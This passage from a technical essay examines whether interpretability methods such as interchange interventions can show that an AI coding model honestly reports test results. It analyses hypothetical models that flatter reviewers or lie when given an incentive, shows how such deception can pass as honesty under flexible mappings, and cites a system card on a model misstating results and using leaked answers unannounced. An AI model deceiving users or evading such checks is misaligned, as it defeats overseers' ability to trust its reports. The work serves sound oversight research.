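Adding more base conversations doesn't help, however varied they are. The score falls only if the reviewer is wrong in some of the *source* conversations. Conversations where the reviewer is wrong are also the hardest to collect, because researchers usually rely on people to label the results, and those labels agree with people's opinions.

### Leaving out the incentive

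An analyst who leaves a variable out of the high-level model may hide it in the mapping. Suppose the conditional liar, which reports the opposite of its belief $B$ when there is an incentive, works in two stages. An early state holds $B$, which always matches the test result. A later state $W$, computed from $B$ and the incentive, holds what the model is about to say, and the report copies $W$.

The analyst's high-level model has one belief variable and one report variable, with the rule that the report copies the belief. Both states are candidates for the belief. If an incentive is present in 1% of conversations, they compare as follows:

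| State treated as the belief | IIA of the honest description | Agreement with the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Early state, $B$ | 99% | 100% |
| Later state, $W$ | 100% | 99% |

An analyst who searches the layers for the location with the highest IIA will choose $W$. The model then appears to report its belief every time, and its lies look like honest mistakes in a mostly accurate belief. Testing more conversations with incentives wouldn't lower the score for $W$, because the network computes $W$ after the incentive has had its effect. $W$ would pass even a test that adds an incentive while holding its value fixed.

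Two things would reveal the problem. First, $W$'s errors would all occur in conversations with an incentive, which is suspicious in a state that is supposed to track test results. Second, if the network uses $B$ to decide whether to repair the code, then $W$ doesn't guide its other actions as a belief should. Neither is visible in a high-level model that contains only a belief and a report.

### When a second description does no harm

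Both descriptions of the liar are accurate about the states they name. The report copies $W$, and it also depends on $B$ and the incentive together. The mistake comes from calling $W$ a belief. So several correct descriptions aren't always a problem, and it would be useful to know when they are.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow two ideas from causal inference that help here. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence settles its value, even when it doesn't settle which hypothesis is true. Applied to a claim about honesty, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of high-level descriptions that have passed the tests, and let $C(\mathcal{H})$ be 1 if description $\mathcal{H}$ implies that the claim is true and 0 otherwise. The tests settle the claim if

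$$C(\mathcal{H}) = C(\mathcal{H}') \quad \text{for all } \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{H}' \in \mathcal{E}.$$

The set can be very large without causing trouble, as long as its members agree about the claim.

Two descriptions can agree even if one is more detailed. Suppose one analyst writes $R = B$, and another finds that the network stores the result as a pointer to a line in the log. If the first description is an abstraction of the second, they make the same predictions about the report in every case that both cover. An analyst can then use the simpler one and lose only detail. It is also harmless for two descriptions to place a value in different locations if the network just copies the value from one location to the other on the way to the report.

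Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, document harmless variety in real language models. In their main task, a model continues a repeated sequence: after A B C D and then A B C, it should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The internal states were also interchangeable when swapped between frequency ranges. Repeated searches within one range returned different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search algorithm.

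To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected it. They didn't look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or in finer features inside a component, so it could still exist there.

Conversely, one circuit can combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of what looks like one task. A circuit extracted from a mixture of two tasks combined both mechanisms, yet was about as faithful as the circuits extracted from each task separately. For honesty, "questions about test results" might be such a mixture. A model could use its belief when a user asks about one test and follow a stock pattern when it summarises fifty.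 A single circuit extracted from both cases could then contain both mechanisms without showing that the model handles the cases differently.

Two descriptions conflict when they imply different answers to the question in some case that nobody has tested. For example, "the report follows the truth" and "the report follows the reviewer's opinion" conflict for any bug the reviewer would miss. Whether a conflict matters depends on which cases the claim covers. If the claim covers only work that reviewers check completely and without error, these two descriptions predict the same reports.

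### Whether prediction and control are enough

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If 159 mappings all predict what a network does and all let people control it, perhaps any of them will do. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and coworkers to choose proxy tasks that should indicate progress towards an ultimate goal, and to judge methods by how well they do on those tasks.

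This works well for many purposes. Suppose a developer wants to stop a coding model from saying "passed" too readily, and finds two places where intervening fixes the problem. The developer can use whichever is more convenient and measure whether the reports improve. If that intervention stops working, they can try the other one.

Assurance is different because people want to rely on the model's reports in cases that nobody has checked. Suppose the honest description and the reviewer's-opinion description have both predicted the results of 1,000 swaps. Both identify the same state, and overwriting it controls the report equally well under either description. Now the model introduces a bug that reviewers can't see. The honest description predicts that the model will disclose the bug, and the reviewer's-opinion description predicts that it won't. The 1,000 successes support both predictions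 equally, so they can't justify relying on the model to disclose the bug.

Joshi and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite failures such as edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question. A pragmatist can answer that a good proxy would have included rephrased questions, and that a good test of honesty would include bugs that reviewers can't see. If so, the two sides have little left to disagree about, because both want tests that separate the rival explanations.

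### Tests designed to separate rivals

Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal which is which, but looking at them, picking them up or weighing them won't, even if the weighing is repeated a thousand times. Similarly, an analyst can write down the rival descriptions of a network, work out what each predicts for various swaps, and run the swaps where the predictions differ.

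Here are three rival descriptions of the coding model. In each experiment, the analyst copies the state that supposedly holds the belief from a source conversation in which the test failed. For the liar, that state is the early state $B$.

| Description | Reviewer knows it failed; no incentive in base | Reviewer thinks it passed; no incentive in base | Reviewer knows it failed; incentive in base |
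|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its belief | "failed" | "failed" | "failed" |
| Reports the reviewer's opinion | "failed" | "passed" | "failed" |
| Lies when there is an incentive | "failed" | "failed" | "passed" |

People are most likely to run the first experiment, but it can't distinguish between any of the three descriptions. The other two experiments together distinguish all three. For the second, the experimenter has to stage a case in which the reviewer is wrong, for example by planting a bug.

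It also helps to include a case where the answer is known, as Makou and colleagues did. For example, researchers could train one copy of a coding model to report the reviewer's opinion and another to report the truth, then check that their experiments distinguish the two. If both copies get a perfect score for honesty, a perfect score for the original model is little evidence that it is honest.

As with unsuspected incentives, these tests can't rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues could list every explanation because their networks were tiny. For a large model, analysts have to rely on a further assumption to rule out the explanations they haven't listed, and it's better to state that assumption than to leave it implicit in the choice of tests.

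### What identifiability results can add

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but argues that it needs additional theory. Identifiability theory is a natural candidate because it studies which assumptions reduce a large equivalence class to a small one.

Joshi and colleagues describe one such result for a method called a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, except for their order and scale. But if two concepts always change together, such as sentiment and topic, or a test result and a reviewer's opinion of it, the method can't recover either one separately. Researchers still need conversations in which the test result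 and the opinion differ, and the theorem gives them a reason to look for these before they trust what the method recovers.

Identifiability results often leave some ambiguity, and it's useful to know whether it is harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study methods that recover a concept as a block of several coordinates without determining the coordinates inside it. They ask which re-descriptions of the low-level model preserve every constructive abstraction built on such blocks. They prove that any invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering of compatible coordinates, preserves all of these abstractions, provided that the analyst keeps track of where each block's coordinates went. Every other invertible re-description breaks at least one of them.

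Their counterexample fits the conditional liar remarkably well. It has two variables, each 0 or 1, and replaces them with

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. Let $x_1$ be the belief and $x_2$ the incentive. Then $y_1$ is 1 when the model believes that the test passed and has no incentive, or believes that it failed and has one. That is exactly when the liar says "passed", so $y_1$ is the later state $W$.

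This re-description is invertible, but it mixes the two blocks, so the analyst now needs both coordinates to recover the belief. Setting the belief to "failed" now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ rather than setting $y_1$ to a fixed value. If the analyst had started with separate blocks for belief and incentive, this change of coordinates would be unsafe under the theorem, but rotating or stretching the coordinates inside the belief block would be safe.

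The theorem assumes that the analyst already has the right blocks and an exact abstraction, which is most of what a study of honesty would need to establish. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on artificial data. They edited a concept in one network and transferred the edit to independently trained ones. This worked in all four networks they tried, after they excluded six others that failed to reconstruct the data accurately. Extending the theorem to approximate abstractions remains an open problem.

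### Finding a description without proposing one

In every experiment so far, someone has proposed a high-level model and then tested it. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements instead.

Their method relies on the idea that many low-level variables affect each other through a small number of shared factors. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if variable $i$ affects variable $j$, $Q_{ik}$ be 1 if variable $i$ feeds into factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ be 1 if factor $k$ affects variable $j$. Then

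$$A_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Q_{ik} = R_{jk} = 1 \text{ for some factor } k.$$

Saulus and colleagues prove that if the system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it for every probability distribution over the outside influences on the system. The method therefore learns which variables affect which, then looks for a small set of factors that accounts for the pattern.

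However, the same pattern can have several sets of factors. Suppose a coding model's report depends on the test log and on signs that the user is hopeful, and its decision to repair the code depends only on the log. Two factors are enough to produce this pattern, and there is more than one way to choose them:

- One factor combines the log and the user's hopes and affects the report. The other takes only the log and affects the repair.
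- One factor takes only the log and affects both the report and the repair. The other takes the user's hopes and affects only the report.

In the first description, the model has separate states for what it says and what it does. In the second, it has one shared belief and an incentive that also influences its reports. Both descriptions give the same $A$, even though they differ on exactly what the shared-use condition is supposed to test.

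To make the factors unique, Saulus and colleagues assume that each one has *anchors*, which are, loosely, low-level variables that feed into only that factor and others that only that factor affects. Neither description above meets this assumption, because in the first the log feeds both factors, and in the second nothing depends on the user's hopes alone. Suppose we also measure the tone of the model's message, and it depends only on the user's hopes. Two factors can then produce the pattern only if one links the log to the report and the repair, and the other links the user's hopes to the report and the tone.

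It is unclear whether a language model has anchors for concepts like these. Nearly every activation has some effect on later ones, so an analyst would first have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore. Saulus and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems with a known answer, and on a network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the results only qualitatively. An unsupervised method also doesn't label the factors it finds. It might find one that affects both the report and the repair, but someone would still have to work out whether that factor stands for the test result or for what a reviewer would believe, using cases where the two differ.

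## Unrestricted mappings let any algorithm fit any network

A single XOR can turn a conditional liar's belief and incentive into a state that looks like an honest belief. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, an analyst with no limit on such re-descriptions can fit any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it.

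### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns abstraction after translation, in which an invertible function transforms each layer's activations before the analyst groups them into high-level variables. For any algorithm and network that meet the theorem's assumptions, some mapping makes the two agree under every intervention that sets these variables to values they take in some run of the network. Interchange interventions are of this kind, so this mapping gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

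The assumptions are:

1. **The inputs are countable**, meaning that someone could in principle put them in a numbered list. This is true of text, because a finite vocabulary gives finitely many strings of each length.
2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
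3. **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer. In theory a language model may be unable to produce certain words, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. **The network has room for the algorithm.** It has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
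5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the correct answer on every input.

The algorithm has to give the correct answers too, but it can reach them by any route.

### How the proof builds a mapping

Suppose a layer of the coding model has two neurons, and only two conversations are possible. The test passed in conversation $a$ and failed in conversation $b$, and the model reports both results correctly. The analyst re-describes the layer with two new coordinates, one to stand for the belief variable $B$ and one left over. The analyst can choose any values as long as both coordinates differ between the conversations, so let $a$ be $(1, 3)$ and $b$ be $(2, 4)$.

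Swapping the first coordinate produces $(2, 3)$ or $(1, 4)$. Neither conversation produces these pairs by itself, so the analyst still has to decide which activations they stand for. By the third assumption, some activations make the model say "failed" and others make it say "passed". The analyst can pick whichever suits the algorithm:

| Swap | New coordinates | Answer needed for $R = B$ | Answer needed for $R = T$ |
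|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ into $a$ | $(2, 3)$ | "failed" | "passed" |
| $a$ into $b$ | $(1, 4)$ | "passed" | "failed" |

Under $R = B$ the report follows the belief variable, and under $R = T$ it comes straight from the test log. The two rules agree on every input, and an intervention was supposed to tell them apart. But each rule fits the same network perfectly under its own mapping. The first coordinate identifies the whole conversation rather than isolating the belief, and the mapping then looks up whether the test passed.

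The full proof extends this to infinitely many inputs. A countable list can't include every real number, so every state that the network reaches can have its own number in every coordinate. There are also enough spare activations for the new combinations, because a network's output changes continuously and activations very close to ones that clearly produce "failed" will produce it too. The analyst can therefore give each combination its own activations, which keeps the mapping invertible. Sutter and colleagues build the mapping layer by layer, using the leftover coordinates to carry the values of earlier variables forward.

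### An older argument about rocks

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical system to perform a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that, in early accounts, a system ran a program as long as its states could be mapped to the program's states in a way that preserved the order of the steps. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, suppose a program goes from "on" to "off" and back to "on". A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of physical states. If we map its first and third states to "on" and its second to "off", the rock counts as having run the program.

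David Chalmers replied that a computation's state has several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must match. The rock fails this test because the mapping doesn't specify what would have happened if one part had been different.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because it succeeds although causal abstraction makes both of Chalmers's demands. The algorithm's variables correspond to separate parts, and those parts respond correctly to interventions. But they are parts of the re-described network, and the re-description can be as contrived as the analyst likes.

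### Finding such mappings in practice

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn these mappings by gradient descent, using distributed alignment search (DAS) with three kinds of mapping. The identity mapping uses the neurons as they are. The linear mapping can rotate or reflect the activations, as in the original method. The third is a reversible network, a nonlinear neural network whose output always determines its input.

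They first repeated the experiment on the same/different task. With linear mappings, IIA for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easiest to find earlier in the network. With a reversible network as the mapping, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so IIA no longer suggested a location for them. On untrained networks, the most complex mapping still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, even though those networks can't do the task.

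The algorithm that stores only the first object's identity had an IIA near 50% under every kind of mapping. This doesn't contradict the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on 1,000 examples, it fitted them with an IIA of over 99%, but with 1,280,000 examples its IIA stayed at or below 55% even on the training data. They concluded that the reversible network was probably too small to represent the mapping. No two of the 1,280,000 inputs had identical activations, so the information was still present but hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest states that didn't. In the inputs, the factor was about two.

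Geiger and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that the theorem's mappings are hard to find, and say that even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them. That is right for this algorithm, but not for the other two that Sutter and colleagues tested on the task.

The results on language models are more worrying. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. Yet the algorithm fitted *untrained* models of all four sizes almost perfectly when the mapping was a reversible network. It also fitted the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less well.

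The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, so it can't explain these scores. A likely explanation is that a swap almost always produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The mapping can send that combination to activations that yield the predicted answer, whether or not the model could produce that answer without the swap. The model's failures would show up in runs without a swap, but IIA counts only runs with one. An analyst should therefore report a model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

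Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to a perfect score in the 410-million-parameter model only once training was complete, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

### What follows for honesty

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss honesty, but their theorem has an uncomfortable implication for it. Suppose a coding model has reported test results correctly in every conversation that researchers tried. We can apply the theorem to those conversations alone:

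- The list of conversations is finite, so it is countable.
- The model's activations probably differ between any two of them. The proof of this covers only random weights, but training would have to make two conversations exactly identical to the network to break it.
- The model can say both "passed" and "failed", and there are presumably activations in each layer that would lead to either answer.
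- The honest algorithm has only a handful of variables, so it easily fits in a large network.
- The model gave the right answer every time, so it solves the task on these conversations.

Some mapping therefore makes the honest algorithm fit perfectly. But the same reasoning applies to a model that reports whatever its reviewer would believe, provided that the reviewer was right in every tested conversation. It also applies to a model that lies only under conditions that never came up. So if $M$ is the finding that a perfect mapping exists,

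$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{honest, correct in every test})}{P(M \mid \text{dishonest, correct in every test})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

Under unrestricted mappings, a perfect score is equally certain whether or not the model implements the proposed algorithm, so it adds nothing to the evidence from the model's answers.

A more detailed honest algorithm doesn't solve this. The shared-use condition requires $B$ to guide the model's actions as well as its reports. But if the actions also match the algorithm's predictions in every tested conversation, we can treat the report and the action as a joint output and apply the theorem again, provided every combination of the two is reachable, including reporting a failure and moving on anyway.

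The fifth assumption does exclude a model that lied during testing. If a flatterer said "passed" after a failed test, its answers differ from the honest algorithm's, so an exact abstraction is impossible. But anyone who checked the answers would already know the model had lied.

None of this applies directly to the results for Alpaca or the trained same/different network, because those experiments allowed only rotations, but that restriction needs a justification.

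### Whether the mapping works on new inputs

The theorem proves only that a mapping exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that it would work on inputs outside that data. Sutter and colleagues accept this and describe the construction in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

How much it helps to test on new inputs depends on what counts as new. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the mappings for untrained models still scored almost perfectly. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex mappings failed on the untrained model, while on the fully trained model the non-linear mapping remained perfect and the linear one scored reasonably high.

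A harder problem is to tell apart two algorithms in a network that does solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three pairs of objects. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be true if the first, second and third pair match. The correct answer is

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) = b \wedge (a \vee c),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The left side suggests an algorithm that computes $a \wedge b$ and $b \wedge c$ and then combines them. The right side suggests one that computes $b$ and $a \vee c$. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first algorithm and another follow the second. They then tested both algorithms on both networks, in the layer where they had trained the variables:

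| Algorithm the network learned | Linear mapping, left-side algorithm | Linear mapping, right-side algorithm | Non-linear mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | Almost no difference |
| Right side | about 0.65 | about 1.00 | Both fit perfectly |

The researchers drew the objects at random, so the test data contained objects that were absent from the mapping's training data. The non-linear mapping generalised to these objects, but the researchers still couldn't use it to identify the algorithm they had trained into the network.

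As with the reviewer's-opinion model, new conversations can expose a wrong description only if they change something that description depends on. For a claim about honesty, they should differ from the training conversations in who is mistaken and who stands to gain, as well as in wording.

### Allowing only linear mappings

Linear mappings gave the right answer in both of these networks. They also did better than non-linear ones on the untrained Pythia models, where they correctly found no algorithm. This is a good practical reason to use them, but it doesn't prove that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia results make the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but that they can't justify it formally. In some cases, the linear mapping's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may be learning part of the task by itself.

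The restriction to linear mappings can also hide real structure. For example, the small recurrent networks that Geiger and colleagues cite encode the identity of each symbol in a sequence in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. If a coding model stored the results of several tests this way, no rotation would separate the tests into their own coordinates. Linear DAS could then give a low IIA for a state that the model uses.

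Linear methods can handle some features with unusual geometry. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, but a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can isolate that plane with a rotation and swap the whole plane at once. Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional.

Missing a real state can lead an analyst to wrongly conclude that a model is honest. If the search misses the honest algorithm, the low score only stops the analyst from claiming that the model is honest. But suppose a model has a linear state that controls both its reports and its answers to follow-up questions, and a separate, non-linear state recording that the test failed. A linear search would find the first state and miss the second. The analyst might then conclude that the model reports what it represents, even though it represents the failure in a form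 the search couldn't detect.

An analyst could also run a non-linear search, but it might find a record of the failure that the model does not represent, because the mapping can compute the result from whatever information about the log the activations contain. One partial solution is to use the non-linear search only to suggest where to look, and then test the candidate on cases that were not part of the search, such as logs in a new format.

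### Penalising complexity

An analyst could allow non-linear mappings but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which can also work out an answer that the network never computes. To address this, some researchers controlled for how much a probe could memorise, others measured how its accuracy rose with its complexity, and others preferred probes that gave a short description of the data. Sutter and colleagues, who list these proposals, think the debate was never settled.

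The Pythia results suggest that the size of the smallest mapping that achieves the best score can show something about what a model has learned, even when the score itself does not. With an eight-layer reversible network as the mapping, IIA on the 410-million-parameter model was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With one or two layers, IIA became perfect only as training progressed. An analyst can compare the smallest mapping's size with the size needed for an untrained copy of the same network, or for a rival algorithm.

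However, which of two algorithms scores higher can depend on how complex a mapping we allow. Suppose $R = B$ scores 92% with a linear mapping and 96% with a small non-linear one, while $R = T$ scores 88% and 100%. Then $R = T$ scores higher only if we allow the non-linear mapping. To choose between them, the analyst has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies the more complex mapping, and there's no agreed way to do that. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Publishing the scores at every level of complexity would at least let a critic see whether the conclusion depends on the analyst's choice.

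### Requiring predictions about new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think a network does implement, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that the theorem fits to it. But they don't think a true claim of implementation is always a good explanation. For example, the circuit $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements the original same/different circuit only after a contrived translation.

They illustrate what can be missing with an imagined child who has solved the same/different task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows, after learning to tell up from down. If the child fails, the child's internal state represented "same" only for some kinds of object. A good explanation therefore has to let us predict how the system will handle inputs we haven't tried.

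The two-conversation mapping fails this test because it gives each known conversation an arbitrary pair of numbers, which don't determine where a third conversation belongs. A mapping that relies on how the network organises information is more likely to place the new conversation correctly. Geiger and colleagues give this as a partial reason to prefer linear mappings.

This reply seems the most useful because it turns a dispute about which mappings are natural into something measurable. However, it also requires more evidence. The claim that the report depends on the belief is easy to establish if it means only that some mapping implements $R = B$. The claim becomes useful when it predicts reports that nobody has checked, but supporting it then takes evidence from cases that differ from those used to find the mapping.

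Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected evidence of this kind in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used internal variables found with linear DAS to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when the questions changed. In the price task from the Alpaca experiments, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

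In their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, the researchers copy the activations for a key variable from the new question into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly, and count how often the result matches the high-level model's prediction. If the results match, the model has probably processed the new question in its usual way, and its answer is more likely to be right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

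They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the price task, the scores were:

| Method | Original format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
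| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes did best on familiar questions but lost most of their advantage when the format changed, while counterfactual simulation lost much less. Across five tasks, each changed in two ways, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On an instruction-following task with longer inputs, it did worse than the model's confidence in its answer, scoring 0.860 compared with 0.931.

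Huang and colleagues also found that, on familiar questions, variables with a higher IIA were generally better predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, but this relationship no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors on changed questions, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Two mappings with nearly the same IIA can therefore differ in how well they predict correctness on new questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better.

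The same method could check individual reports from a coding model. An analyst would copy $B$ from a new conversation into several well-understood ones and see whether their reports change to match the new one. If they don't, the new report may not have come from $B$, and a person should check it. But Huang and colleagues predicted whether answers were *correct*, and a false report can pass this check if $B$ itself is mistaken, because copying $B$ would produce the same false report in the other conversations. They also changed the questions only in ways that gave the model no incentive to answer falsely, such as adding typos or a distracting sentence or switching the language, so their results don't show whether the method would work when a model has such an incentive.

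## What an abstraction result can support in a safety case

Suppose researchers have found a rotation that isolates the coding model's belief variable $B$, measured a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on varied conversations, and staged cases in which the reviewer is mistaken, as the earlier experiments require. The developer now wants to tell customers that they can rely on what the model writes about its tests. The developer needs an argument to support that claim, and interchange interventions cannot establish all of its premises.

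*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls safety cases "structured, defensible arguments". To defend a claim that a model is honest, the developer has to say which premise each piece of evidence supports, and how strongly.

### Six premises

The conclusion would be something like "this model is honest about whether its tests passed, on the work this company will give it". It needs six premises:

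1. $B$ represents whether the test passed.
2. The report depends on $B$ and not on incentives.
3. The high-level model matches the network closely enough in deployment.
4. No rival description that has survived testing implies dishonesty.
5. The analyst had good reasons for allowing the mappings that the search allowed.
6. The result survives further training and new contexts.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Strongest form of that evidence |
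|---|---|---|
| 1. Content | Cases where the test result differs from what people believe about it | Judgement, informed by experiments |
| 2. Dependence | Swaps of $B$ with and without an incentive | Statistical bound for the incentives tested; proof in a tiny network |
| 3. Close match | Swaps on a random sample of real work | Statistical bound |
| 4. No dishonest rival | Experiments on which the rivals disagree | Proof that the experiments separate the listed rivals; judgement that the list is complete |
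| 5. Mappings | Untrained networks as controls; predictions about new cases | Judgement |
| 6. Survival | The same tests on each new version | Statistical bound for each version tested; judgement about the next |

The mathematics can't establish the first premise, because the equations are the same whatever we call the variables. If we renamed $B$ "what a reviewer would believe", the same proof that the report follows $B$ would support a claim of flattery instead of a claim of honesty.

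Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort evidence. The bottom rung covers correlations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. In their example, making a model refuse requests by changing its activations shows that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that the analyst has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A swap in one conversation can show what the coding model would have reported in that conversation, but a safety case mostly concerns future conversations.

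This matters for the second premise because we can't list every possible incentive. In the six-variable model, $I$ has only two values, so a proof could cover both. In real work, an incentive might be a hopeful user, a deadline, or a remark that the last contractor lost the job over a failed test. Experiments can bound the failure rate only for the kinds of incentive they include.

The third premise depends on how testing differs from deployment. Let $\epsilon$ be the failure rate in testing, and suppose that no type of conversation is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the tests. Then

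$$\epsilon_{\text{deployed}} \le w\,\epsilon.$$

As we saw, 3,000 random swaps without a failure bound $\epsilon$ at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If some types of conversation are up to $w = 30$ times as common in deployment as in the tests, the bound rises to 3%. If a type of conversation never occurred in the tests, no finite $w$ works, so there is no bound. A developer could estimate $w$ for the types it knows how to count, such as conversations with long logs or angry users, but not for a type that nobody has noticed.

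For the sixth premise, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) shows how unevenly honesty can change between versions. The new model was less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But on the MASK benchmark it contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. The main reason was that it was more willing to follow system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that asked for falsehoods it considered harmless, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. It also used leaked answers without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more than Mythos 5 did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A safety case for honesty "in general" would have hidden the opposite changes in the first two measures.

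Proving one of the six premises helps most when the other five are already secure. Suppose a critic gives each premise a probability of 95%. The probability that all six hold could then be as low as $1 - 6 \times 0.05 = 70\%$. If the developer replaces the experiments for the second premise with a proof, this minimum rises only to 75%. These probabilities are invented, and critics will disagree about them.

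Honesty isn't all that the customers need, either. They want the report to match the test result $X$, and

$$P(R \neq X) \le P(R \neq B) + P(B \neq X).$$

If the report departs from $B$ in at most 0.1% of cases and $B$ is wrong in at most 3%, then at most 3.1% of reports are false. Nearly all of that risk comes from cases where the report matches $B$ but $B$ is wrong, which better swaps wouldn't reduce. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that $B$ is accurate.

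### What can be proved

Once we fix the network, the high-level model, the mapping, the inputs and the interventions, the claim that the high-level model abstracts the network is a mathematical statement that we can in principle prove or disprove. The four-row table for the hand-built same/different network was such a proof.

The same approach works on a large model if the input set is small. A company could pick 1,000 conversations and run all 1,000,000 swaps of $B$ between them. If every swap gave the predicted report, the company would have proved that the description is right about those swaps, but it would have shown nothing about any other conversation. A random sample of 3,000 swaps from real work would prove less, but it would be better evidence that the description holds for future customers. Whether evidence is a proof is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a safety case.

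Researchers have to use a network's structure to prove something about inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small one-layer transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, lists of four, and a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by checking them all. But there are about $10^{18}$ lists of ten, so checking every list soon becomes impractical.

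The networks paid more attention to larger numbers and then copied what they attended to. A proof can use this instead of going through every list. Suppose the largest number always gets at least 90% of the attention, which raises the score of the right answer by at least 9 points over any rival, and the other numbers can lower that lead by at most 2. The right answer then wins by at least 7 points on every list, and the proof never had to consider the lists one at a time. (These figures are invented.)

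Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. This makes proof length a useful measure of an explanation, because an analyst who has misunderstood the network will struggle to find a short proof with a tight bound.

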